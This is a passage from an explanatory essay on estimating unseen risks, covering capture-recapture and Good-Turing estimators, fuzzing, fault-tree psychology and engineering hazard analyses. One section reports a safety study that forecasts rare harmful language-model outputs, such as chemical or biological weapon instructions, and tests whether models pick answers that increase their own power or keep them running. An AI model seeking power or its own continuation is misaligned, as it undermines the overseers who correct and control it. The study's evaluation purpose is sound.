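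The two warehouse teams are in the range where the method did worst, and the insurer would need to know how far off his own estimate was before he could correct it. The simple formula belongs to the family in the table's second row, so he might divide his estimate of 60 by 0.55 and get 109. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction, adjusting the estimate for each of eight documents by the typical error on the other seven. The median error improved, but the estimates became more scattered. Those that had been far too low stayed too low, while those that had been nearly right became too high.

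Low estimates are common elsewhere too. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reported them in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* and attributed them to assumptions that don't fully hold in software development. But when Runeson and Wohlin later ran an experiment with inspectors reading C programs, the estimates were consistently too high. They explained that the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects, which left little room for an estimate to be too low.

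A simple alternative to the formulas is to ask the inspectors. In one study that Briand and colleagues cite, inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of their guesses was zero. Individual guesses may still have been far too high or too low, and the inspectors were judging a familiar kind of document. But the result suggests that asking an experienced team how much it has missed is worth the few minutes it takes.

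### Hazards seen once and hazards seen twice

With a long record of observations, the insurer can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing formula, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates this chance as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

Suppose he reads 200 accident reports from similar warehouses, each naming one hazard as the cause. Twelve hazards appear once, six appear twice, and the rest appear more often. The chance that the next report will name a hazard he hasn't seen is about 12/200, or 6%. To see why, imagine removing one report at random. Its hazard is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the 12 that appear once. That happens 6% of the time, and the next report should name a new hazard about as often.

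This estimate doesn't tell him how many unseen hazards there are. A 6% chance could be made up of 12 hazards with a probability of 0.5% each, or 600 with a probability of 0.01% each. As Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, explain, Chao argued in 1984 that one can always fit arbitrarily many rare kinds into the missing probability. She considered a single best estimate unreasonable and offered a lower bound instead. If f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, the number of unseen kinds should be at least about

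f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the example this is 144/12, or 12 unseen hazards. (The full formula also multiplies by (n − 1)/n, which makes almost no difference here.)

The bound comes from comparing three expected numbers. If a hazard has probability p of being the cause in any one report, then over n reports

- it never appears with probability (1 − p)ⁿ
- it appears once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹
- it appears twice with probability ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

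If every hazard has the same p, adding these up over all hazards shows that the expected number of unseen hazards equals the formula's value exactly. If the probabilities differ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number is at least as large as that value, and it can be much larger. For instance, 600 hazards with a probability of 0.01% each would produce about 12 single appearances in 200 reports, while about 588 would remain unseen.

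The bound holds for expected numbers, so a particular estimate can exceed the true number by chance. This is likely when the counts are small. If 13 hazards had been seen once and five twice, instead of 12 and six, the estimate would be 17.

### When nothing has happened yet

The record often contains no events of the kind that worries the insurer. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After n trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n.

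For a clean record of 50 decisions, the rule gives the insurer an upper limit of 6%. To bring the limit down to his break-even point of about 1%, he would need around 300 decisions without a disaster. The rule works only if future decisions resemble past ones and he would have noticed any disaster. If the ether bottles arrived last month, earlier years without an incident don't count as trials.

### Software testing as a search for species

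The largest tests of these estimators come from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as an animal and each path it takes through the software as a species. A previously unseen crash would be a new species, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new species gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new crash.

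In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-handling library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance was less than one in a million.

Chao's formula was less steady. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370. At 24 hours the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and was finding few new ones, so the first estimate appears to have been about 18% too high and the second about 4% too low. One likely reason is that the formula assumes the probability of finding each path is fixed, whereas this fuzzer concentrates on inputs similar to those that reached new paths.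 The same problem would arise in a warehouse if an investigator followed up interesting leads.

Böhme then tested the estimators on six programs, with ten runs of each. The estimated number of paths came within 10% of the reference value within 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two. The reference value was itself an estimate, made after 100 hours of the same run, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors common to both estimates. A longer run of one program gave a more independent check. At 100 hours the fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths on average, and the formula implied that a third of the total was still missing. By 800 hours the average had risen to about 10,800, which confirmed that many paths had been missing at 100 hours.

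Later work gave less reason to trust estimates of the total. Liyanage and colleagues first looked at week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs to see where new discoveries levelled off. On a suitable scale, only one program showed any sign of this. They then compared seven estimators. Where nobody knew the true maximum, all seven predicted "false peaks", supposed maximums that the fuzzers reached and then passed.

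Good-Turing estimates tend to err in the opposite direction. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one input can reach a whole group of new pieces of code at once, because each piece leads to the next. In their illustration, the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program, and the number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of more than 10. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the new estimator's typical error was about a fifth of the old one's. A tester who waited for the old estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the new estimate.

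An insurer who collects whole accident investigations, each naming several causes, should count the same way. Otherwise, a single unusual accident with ten new causes would make the record look far less complete than it is.

Estimates of how many kinds of hazard are missing tend to be too low, while Good-Turing estimates of the chance of meeting a new kind tend to be too high. Both errors can occur in the same program, because there may be many unseen kinds that are all very rare. The chance is more useful for deciding whether to accept a risk, and overestimating it is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

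*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) similarly argues that a company deciding whether to release software should estimate the chance that a user encounters an undiscovered defect, rather than the number of undiscovered defects. The paper estimates this chance by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the number of reports, and argues that the estimate also covers defects hidden behind other undiscovered defects. If 1% of users would open a menu that no tester has opened, at most 1% can reach the defects behind it, however many there are. The company therefore doesn't need to know how much of the program remains unexplored, but its testers do need to use the software much as its customers will.

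### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test whether a harmful behaviour will appear in a much larger deployment. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company whose models they tested.

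A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers therefore estimate a probability p of the harmful behaviour for each query, rather than recording only whether it occurred. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten queries with the highest scores. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to forecast the highest probability they would find among many more queries.

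The main experiment used 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. Each forecast was based on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and was compared with results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries in the test.

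They also tested whether different instructions about a model's role would lead it to choose answers that increased its own power or kept it running. Here the forecast probabilities were off by only 0.05 on average. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and the model might behave differently in open-ended use.

If 900 queries produce no harmful answer, the rule of three lets us conclude only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 1 in 300. The new method extracts more information from the same queries because it uses how close each one came to producing harm. It assumes that later queries will be of the same kind as those in the test, but people who want harmful answers will change their approach when it fails.

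Jones and colleagues also have to specify a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so their method can estimate the rate of a known kind of failure but not how many other kinds exist. Good-Turing estimation and Chao's formula address unknown kinds, but only if someone examines each answer closely enough to recognise a new kind of failure.

### What the estimates cannot reach

Suppose the warehouse has another 40 hazards that neither inspection team has learned to recognise, including the peroxides, which brings the true total to 100. The lists still have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. Accident records have the same limit. If investigators always blame explosions in the solvent store on static discharge, peroxides never appear in the reports. They therefore don't change the number of hazards seen once or twice, and no formula based on those numbers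 can detect them.

This also applies to the tests of the estimators. The "known" defects in the NASA documents were those that somebody had eventually found, and Böhme notes that his claims cover only the inputs his fuzzer could generate. Planting hazards doesn't help either, because nobody can plant a kind they haven't heard of. A team from another trade may help here too, because hazards that the first team can't see may be only hard for the new team to find.

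A count also doesn't show how severe the missing hazards are. Ten missing hazards might be ten loose floor tiles, or nine loose tiles and a shelf of explosive ether. The 6% figure from the accident reports is closer to what the insurer needs, but it is only the chance that any given accident will have a new cause. If the warehouse has a 10% chance of an accident each year, the chance of one with a new cause is about 0.6% a year. That is below the break-even point of about 1% for a loss of 1,000, but far above the break-even point of about 0.01% for a loss of 100,000. The insurer can't tell from the reports which loss to expect from a hazard that none of them mentions.

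He could repeat the calculation with serious hazards only, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate. Suppose the first team listed four serious hazards and the second listed three, with two on both lists. The estimated total is six and the combined list has five, so an estimated one is missing. If only one serious hazard were on both lists, the estimated total would be 12 and the combined list would have six, so the estimate of what is missing would rise from one to six.

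## Experiments on how people read incomplete lists

An insurer with a single list and no accident records can't use any of these formulas. Like most readers of risk assessments, he has to judge how much the list leaves out. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by removing entries from a list and asking readers to estimate how much falls under "everything else."

### The car that would not start

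Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Fault Trees* (1978). They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

Participants imagined 100 trips on which a starting failure had delayed the driver by at least a minute, and divided these delays among the branches. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

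Leaving the ignition system off a fault tree does not change how often ignition systems fail. When branches are removed, people should therefore assign "all other problems" its old share plus the shares of the missing branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the share people actually assigned, and include results for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

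| | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All other problems" in the full tree | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Removed branches in the full tree | 39.0% | 53.3% | 38.1% |
| What "all other problems" should have received | 46.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |
| What it received | 14.0% | 22.7% | 21.5% |

On the same pruned tree, the students moved about 16% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the mechanics moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the similarity when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference between the two groups is uncertain. It is clearer that the mechanics moved less than half of what they should have.

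In a second study that repeated the result, participants also estimated how likely the car was to fail to start for any reason. Those who had seen a pruned tree gave lower estimates than those who had seen the full one. This matters more to the insurer than the first result because a shorter list of hazards can make the whole warehouse look safer.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree's branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made people see it as more important. An officer who lists "fire in the solvent store" and "fire in the loading bay" separately may therefore make fire look like a bigger problem than if she had listed "fire" once.

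The figures for what "all other problems" should have received are other people's guesses, which nobody checked against records of breakdowns. Those guesses also varied between groups. With the full tree, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery, while mechanics attributed 41% to it. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depended on which tree they saw, but it doesn't show how accurate the answers were.

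### Why the remainder gets too little

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein thought the students overlooked problems that weren't shown to them. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. When the ignition branch was on the page, the students didn't have to think of ignition failures for themselves. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same underestimate among managers in the hospitality industry and also attributed it to availability.

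In the same year, Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested that people may redefine the remaining branches. A student who sees no branch for the starting system might count a dead starter motor under "battery", since either fault can leave the car silent when the driver turns the key. If so, a low figure for "all other problems" is less worrying, because the reader still has the missing causes in mind and has counted them under other branches.

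If people simply forget the missing branches, the remaining ones should grow in proportion, and the published averages allow a rough check of this. They did in the students' first pruned tree, where the battery's share was 1.40 times the fuel system's, compared with 1.37 times in the full tree. In the other two groups the growth was uneven. Among the mechanics, the fuel system's share rose from less than a quarter of the battery's to nearly half. Some mechanics may have moved missing causes into the fuel branch, but with groups this small the uneven growth could easily be chance.

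A third explanation is that readers trust whoever drew the tree. The instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies", which suggests that anything missing is minor. Suppose a student is 90% sure that the tree covers the main causes, and would give "everything else" 10% if it does and 47% if it doesn't. Her answer should be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 47%, or about 14%, which is what the first group of students gave. The averages alone therefore can't show whether students forgot the missing causes or reasonably trusted whoever drew the tree.

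To separate the possible explanations for the underestimate, Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, varied how credible the tree's cover story was. They also watched people come up with causes, which tests availability, and sort causes into branches, which tests ambiguity. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity adds to the problem whenever a tree's designer can't remove it. None of the underestimate came from credibility, although participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible.

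So trust doesn't seem to be why people misread these trees, although it can still be a good reason to read a list as nearly complete. If a competent officer had orders to list the ten largest hazards, and the insurer knows less about warehouses than she does, he may reasonably assume that any hazard she left out is smaller than the tenth. But if the tenth has a 1% chance of causing a loss, thirty smaller ones could together have a much higher chance of causing one. And he has no reason to assume that a hazard she has never heard of is smaller than the tenth, since she couldn't have ranked it.

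*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject judged pruned lists more accurately than people who knew less, but still gave too little weight to the missing categories. None of these tasks reproduces a professional assessment. The participants answered from memory, whereas a safety officer can walk round the building, ask colleagues and come back to the list next week, which should help her. But she usually reads a list that she or her department wrote, and an author may find it harder than a stranger would to believe that the list is incomplete.

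The removed branches were also ordinary causes that most drivers have heard of, so the experiments measure how often people overlook things they know. An experimenter can't easily prune a branch for a hazard that nobody has thought of, and even perfect recall wouldn't help people notice that such a hazard was missing.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

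P(A, B) = s(A) / ( s(A) + s(B) )

The main assumption is about unpacking, which means replacing a general description with a list of its parts. If A covers the separate possibilities A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, or makes those possibilities more vivid. "A fire, a spill or an explosion" should therefore seem at least as likely as "an accident", even if no other kind of accident can happen.

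In the car experiment, the students' percentages for the full tree can serve as the supports. Battery, fuel and engine then have a combined support of 53.3, and everything else has 46.8 when the tree lists it branch by branch. In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" covers all of those other causes. Students gave it 14%, which implies a support of only about 8.7, because 8.7 / (53.3 + 8.7) is 14%. That is barely more than the 7.8 it had in the full tree, where it didn't cover the starting system, the ignition or mischief.

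For the visible branches, the same number implies shares of 43% for the battery, 31% for fuel and 12% for the engine, which all match the students' answers to the nearest whole number. The theory fits the second pruned tree less well. It implies 29% for the ignition system, but the students gave 34%.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the idea by giving physicians short descriptions of patients. For a young woman with abdominal pain, some physicians saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Others saw the same two diagnoses plus three more, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Both figures cover the same possibilities, so physicians judged the diagnoses missing from the shorter list less likely than when some of them were named. A physician with the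 shorter list might therefore be slower to order a test for something that wasn't on it.

*Support Theory* also predicts that judged probabilities of a single event and its opposite add up to 100%, but those of three or more possibilities add up to more. The second pattern is called subadditivity, because the whole is given a lower probability than the sum of its parts. *Medicine in words and numbers* found subadditivity in three diagnosis problems. Totals exceeded 100% with both short and long lists, whether people answered in words or numbers, and the excess was larger with the long lists.

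### Could the effect be noise?

Subadditivity may not need a special theory of descriptions. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) derives it from random errors in what people recall. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reaches a similar result by assuming that people imagine a small number of cases and combine them with a mild prior towards 50%. If someone imagines N cases, and the prior counts as α extra cases for and α against, her average estimate of a true probability p is

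(Np + α) / (N + 2α)

With N at 10 and α at 1, she judges a hazard with a true probability of 10% to have a probability of about 17%. If she judges three such hazards separately, her estimates add up to 50%. If no two of them can occur together and she judges the probability that any one of the three occurs, she estimates 33%. For M such hazards, the sum of her separate estimates exceeds her single estimate by (M − 1)α / (N + 2α), so the excess grows with the number of entries on the list. When the possibilities cover everything, the excess is (M − 2)α / (N + 2α). This is zero when M is 2, which is why two judgments add up to 100% on average.

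This explains the physicians' totals without assuming that they forgot anything. But noise can't fully explain the car results. The shares had to add up to 100%, so noise would pull each of the four branches in a pruned tree towards 25%. It might have lowered "all other problems" from 47% towards 25%, but not to the 14% that the students gave it.

A related idea is that people who know very little divide the probability evenly among the possibilities a question suggests. They would give Sunday a 50% chance if asked whether it will be the hottest day of the week, which suggests two possibilities, but 14% if asked which day will be the hottest, which suggests seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before anyone collected data. It repeated experiments that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published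 in 2003. The effect was clear for a question about the weather. For one about a sports competition it depended on the statistical test, and for one about business it didn't appear. A second study with different wording did find it. The way a list divides up the possibilities can therefore change people's estimates, but apparently not in every subject.

Itemising a risk can even make it look smaller when the list gives a probability for each item. In research on the "unlikelihood effect", people who read several small probabilities for the separate ways an outcome could happen judged it less likely than people who read only the total. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* found the effect again, at a large size of 0.70 standard deviations. In a version with a pie chart, the effect shrank to 0.23 and disappeared once the researchers excluded people who misreported the total. A version with a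 maths problem showed no effect.

A longer list of hazards makes people more worried when they estimate the probabilities themselves, but may make them less worried when the list shows a small probability for each hazard. An officer who writes "0.5%" beside each of ten hazards should probably also write the total at the bottom.

### Omission neglect and what reduces it

Consumer researchers use the term "omission neglect" for insensitivity to missing information. In experiments by David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and their colleagues, people who read a short description of a product often formed opinions nearly as firm as if they had read a full one. They were more cautious if they knew that kind of product well or could compare it with a rival that had a fuller description. For example, reading about battery life in one camera's leaflet makes people notice that another camera's leaflet doesn't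 mention it.

Kardes and colleagues also found that people neglect omissions less if they think about what they want to know before they read the description. In the car experiment, the students read a warning that the categories probably didn't cover everything, but it wasn't enough. A general warning leaves readers to think of the missing items while they are looking at a list of other items, but someone who writes down her own criteria first has already thought of some of them. The insurer could likewise list the hazards he expects before he opens the officer's inventory. This would catch a hazard that he knows about but might otherwise forget to look for.

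Newspapers are also, in effect, incomplete lists of hazards. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of the deaths that two American newspapers reported in alternate months over a year. One paper reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes, and the other reported 208 from homicide and one from diabetes. Nationally, diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide. Yet students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, estimated that homicide caused far more deaths a year than diabetes.

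People's estimates of deaths from 41 causes had a correlation of about 0.70 with newspaper coverage. After the researchers allowed for the true number of deaths, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. They point out that influence could also run the other way, with editors printing what readers already think important. Either way, readers didn't correct for what newspapers leave out.

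Mentioning a hazard can also make it seem too large. Slovic and colleagues report that leading researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) soon regretted telling the public about remote risks of contamination. People went on to discuss hypothetical dangers as if they were real. A longer list therefore won't always give readers a more accurate picture, since some will worry too much about the added hazards.

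### When people reason well from silence

People reason much better about missing information when they know exactly what is missing. Oaksford and Hahn tested this with short dialogues in which one person argued, from trial results, that a drug did or did not have side effects. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be. They found the argument that the drug was safe more convincing after fifty trials without side effects than after one, and more convincing if the listener already tended to believe it. They also gave negative evidence less weight than positive evidence. These results fit the Bayesian account of arguments from ignorance.

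Anne Hsu and her colleagues studied how people learn when an event is absent from the data. The event may be possible but not have occurred yet, or it may never occur, and the right conclusion depends on how surprising its absence is. In two experiments, people distinguished coincidental absences from meaningful ones much as a simple Bayesian model did.

These results are compatible with the car experiment because the tasks differ. In Oaksford and Hahn's dialogues, the question names side effects, so participants don't have to think of them, whereas the students with the pruned tree had to think of ignition failures without help. It seems that people can weigh an absence sensibly once someone has pointed it out, and that noticing it is harder. An insurer who asks "would she have listed peroxides if there were any?" is doing the easier task, but he must already have thought of peroxides to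 ask.

### Games about silence

When a list comes from an interested party, readers also have to allow for deliberate omissions. The economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested how well people do this in a laboratory game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can show it to a receiver or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the secret number.

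If disclosure unravels as it did for the ten warehouses, a receiver who sees no number should guess 1. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so their silence was profitable. For example, if receivers typically guess 2.5 when they see nothing, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

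Receivers were too trusting mainly when they didn't get repeated feedback about the undisclosed numbers. This is discouraging for the insurer, who may wait years to learn what an owner withheld, and may never learn it if no accident happens. His task is also harder because, unlike the receivers in the game, he may not know whether there is anything to disclose.

### Surprises in the laboratory

A few economists have tried to study unawareness by surprising people in an experiment. Wenjun Ma and Burkhard Schipper asked whether such a surprise changes people's willingness to take risks. Participants chose repeatedly between a sure payment and a lottery. Everyone faced the same choices in the first and last phases, but the lottery in the middle phase differed between groups. Some groups knew that it had outcomes nobody had described to them, and one group was unaware of some of its outcomes.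 Choices in the last phase did not differ significantly between the groups.

This supports the idea that discoveries don't change how people rank lotteries with known odds, which is a condition behind reverse Bayesianism (the rule that old probabilities keep their ratios when a new possibility appears). But Ma and Schipper called their result preliminary, and an earlier experiment by Friederike Mengel, Elias Tsakas and Alexander Vostroknutov found the opposite. Among its more than 500 participants, those who had dealt with a poorly described lottery later avoided high-variance lotteries more than the others did. The evidence is divided, but an insurer who has just had a nasty surprise may become more cautious about unrelated risks.

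Christoph Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two preregistered experiments. Participants formed beliefs about a set of outcomes, and then an outcome appeared that they had no reason to expect. Their revised beliefs didn't depart systematically from the rule, so on average the relative probabilities they gave the old outcomes stayed roughly the same. Because the surprise was neutral, the experiments didn't test the case that gives the rule the most trouble, in which the new outcome is also evidence about the old ones. Participants also didn't seem to expect an unknown outcome before one appeared, so like the students with the pruned tree, they gave it too little probability.

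## How complete engineering hazard analyses have proved to be

Engineers who analyse hazards for a living don't rely on what comes to mind, as the students with the pruned fault tree had to. They follow procedures that take them through a system in a fixed order, so that they have to consider every part of it. Four methods are common:

- Fault tree analysis works back from an unwanted event. The analyst takes a solvent fire, asks how it could happen, and then asks the same about each answer. A fire needs vapour and a spark, and vapour needs a leak or an open drum.
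- In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team of about five or six goes through a process part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "No flow" in a ventilation duct means that vapour collects in the store.
- FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) goes component by component. The analyst asks how each component could fail and what the failure would do to the next level of the system.
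- STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from a diagram of which parts of a system control which others. The analyst looks for control actions that could be unsafe because they are missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or too long, such as a controller that switches off the fans during a leak.

Each method has its own gaps. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that FMEA considers one cause at a time. It can therefore miss two faults that are dangerous only in combination. A fault tree contains only causes of the event at its top.

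None of the four procedures would be certain to find the peroxides in the warehouse. A HAZOP examines flows through a process, so it could miss old bottles sitting on a shelf. An analyst using FMEA would list the bottles and could write "leaks" and "breaks" beside them, but would add "explodes" only if someone in the room knew the chemistry. The procedures help people to look everywhere, which is an improvement on relying on memory, but people still have to recognise the hazards they see.

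### Several teams, one plant

One way to test these methods is to have several teams analyse the same plant independently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised such an exercise between 1988 and 1990, in which eleven teams from several countries analysed an ammonia store with undersea and underground pipelines. According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the teams' final results differed very widely, but nobody could trace the reasons in enough detail.

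A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those reasons. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes its results. Seven teams, from companies, universities and government bodies, analysed another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes at −33°C, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and places where ships and trucks unloaded. All the teams received the same documents, made the same site visit and could ask the staff questions.

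To look for hazards, some teams then worked down from a major release to its causes, some worked up from individual faults, and some divided the plant into areas and used checklists based on past accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the resulting scenarios differed "substantially in detail", but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

The teams agreed on the scenarios that mattered most for calculating the risk. According to a footnote, it would be misleading to conclude the same about preventing accidents, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and the measures against them. Anyone who looks at an ammonia tank will probably list "the tank ruptures", but preventing the rupture requires knowing which events could cause it. The teams' sets of such events were "very different" and only partly overlapped. How complete their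 lists seem therefore depends on whether one compares the accidents or the events that lead to them.

Lauridsen and colleagues didn't quantify the overlap. They thought completeness uncertainty, the uncertainty about what an analysis has left out, could hardly be measured, and that the teams' lists and diagrams could only be compared side by side. The teams had also dropped some hazards on purpose. Most removed every scenario in the mildest consequence category, however frequent. A hazard missing from a team's final selection may therefore have been on its first list.

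### How far the estimates differed

To compare numbers, the organisers gave all the teams a common set of accidents. Six teams estimated how often each would happen. These are some of the lowest and highest answers:

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm ruptures or disconnects | once in 6.7 million years | once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | once in 50 million years | once in 2,500 years | 20,000 |
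| Ship unloading arm ruptures or disconnects | once in 240,000 years | once in 170 years | 1,400 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | once in 100 million years | once in a million years | 100 |
| One of the pressurised tanks ruptures | once in 2 million years | once in 77,000 years | 26 |

(The closing summary of the project's report gives other ranges for some accidents. The ratio is only 6 for the pipe but still 14,000 for the truck arm.)

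The teams' assumptions explain much of the gap between their estimates for the pipe. One team counted 100 metres of it, assumed one failure per 10 million metres each year, and counted the pipe as in use for 20 hours a year. Multiplying these gives a rupture about once in 44 million years. Another team counted 900 metres, assumed twice the failure rate and treated the pipe as always in use, which gives a rupture about once in 5,600 years. These three differences alone make the second team's estimated rupture rate nearly 8,000 times as high as the first team's.

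The highest estimate came from a team that counted only ten metres of pipe. Most of its figure came from a separate estimate for outside impacts, which would include a vehicle hitting the pipe. So which accident causes a team includes can affect its estimate more than how carefully it measures the pipe.

The six teams agreed much more closely on the ranking of the accidents than on their frequencies. All of them put the rupture of a truck's tank at or near the bottom. The seventh team didn't estimate frequencies and instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, because that accident required four failures. Four of the other six teams had put the ship's arm first. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers means little without judging how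 good each barrier is. An insurer who checks only that every hazard on a list has a safeguard is making the same mistake.

Estimates of the harm also varied. One team calculated that if a ship's tank ruptured, ammonia would spread 65 metres at a dangerous concentration, while another team calculated 10 kilometres.

Most clients commission only one analysis, so they never see this variation. The analysis may include a margin of error, but in an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams. If an insurer has a single report, a second team's answer would therefore probably fall outside the report's error range more often than that range implies.

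The seven teams' agreement on the main hazards is weak evidence that nothing was missing, because they had all read the same documents and questioned the same staff.

### One braking system, two methods

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a car collision avoidance system that detects obstacles with radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards, and an STPA analysis from an earlier study had found 22. The two analyses found 30 distinct hazards in total, of which FMEA missed 11 and STPA missed 8.

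The researchers conclude that the two methods deliver similar results. That is fair for the number of hazards and the types of error behind them, since both lists were mainly software and component faults. But using only FMEA would have left out more than a third of the combined list, and using only STPA more than a quarter. The STPA analysis also included more detail about causes, which the researchers attribute to the method's prompts.

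Their diagram shows 13 shared hazards, but their table matches only 11 of STPA's entries to FMEA's, because two of STPA's entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. With 11 matches, the capture-recapture formula from ecology estimates a total of about 38 hazards, including eight that neither method found. This estimate is rough because it comes from one small system and two lists.

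Neither method found any hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this may be because the system needs little human input. But a driver who trusts the automatic brakes might stop watching the road, and if that should be listed as a hazard, both methods missed it.

In 2006, construction researchers Gregory Carter and Simon Smith compared the written plans for three British projects with the hazards of the work. The plans identified at most 90% of the hazards at a nuclear site, 73% on a railway project and 67% on a project that combined railway and general construction. The nuclear industry's stricter safety rules may explain its better result, but three projects are too few to establish that. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers could count only hazards that somebody had recognised.

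### Checking an analysis against later accidents

One could test an old hazard analysis by checking whether it listed the accidents that happened later. Researchers have done surprisingly little of this. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found far less research on whether such analyses are valid than their wide use in industry would suggest. Rob Alexander and co-authors note that defenders of the method answer critics by separating good analyses from bad ones, and call such review a "black art" in its own right.

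*Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) sets out criteria for reliability (whether a repeated analysis would give the same answer) and validity (whether the analysis measures what it should). Using examples that include the siting of a liquefied natural gas plant, the book concludes that analyses do not generally meet these criteria, though some do under certain conditions, depending on what the analysis is for.

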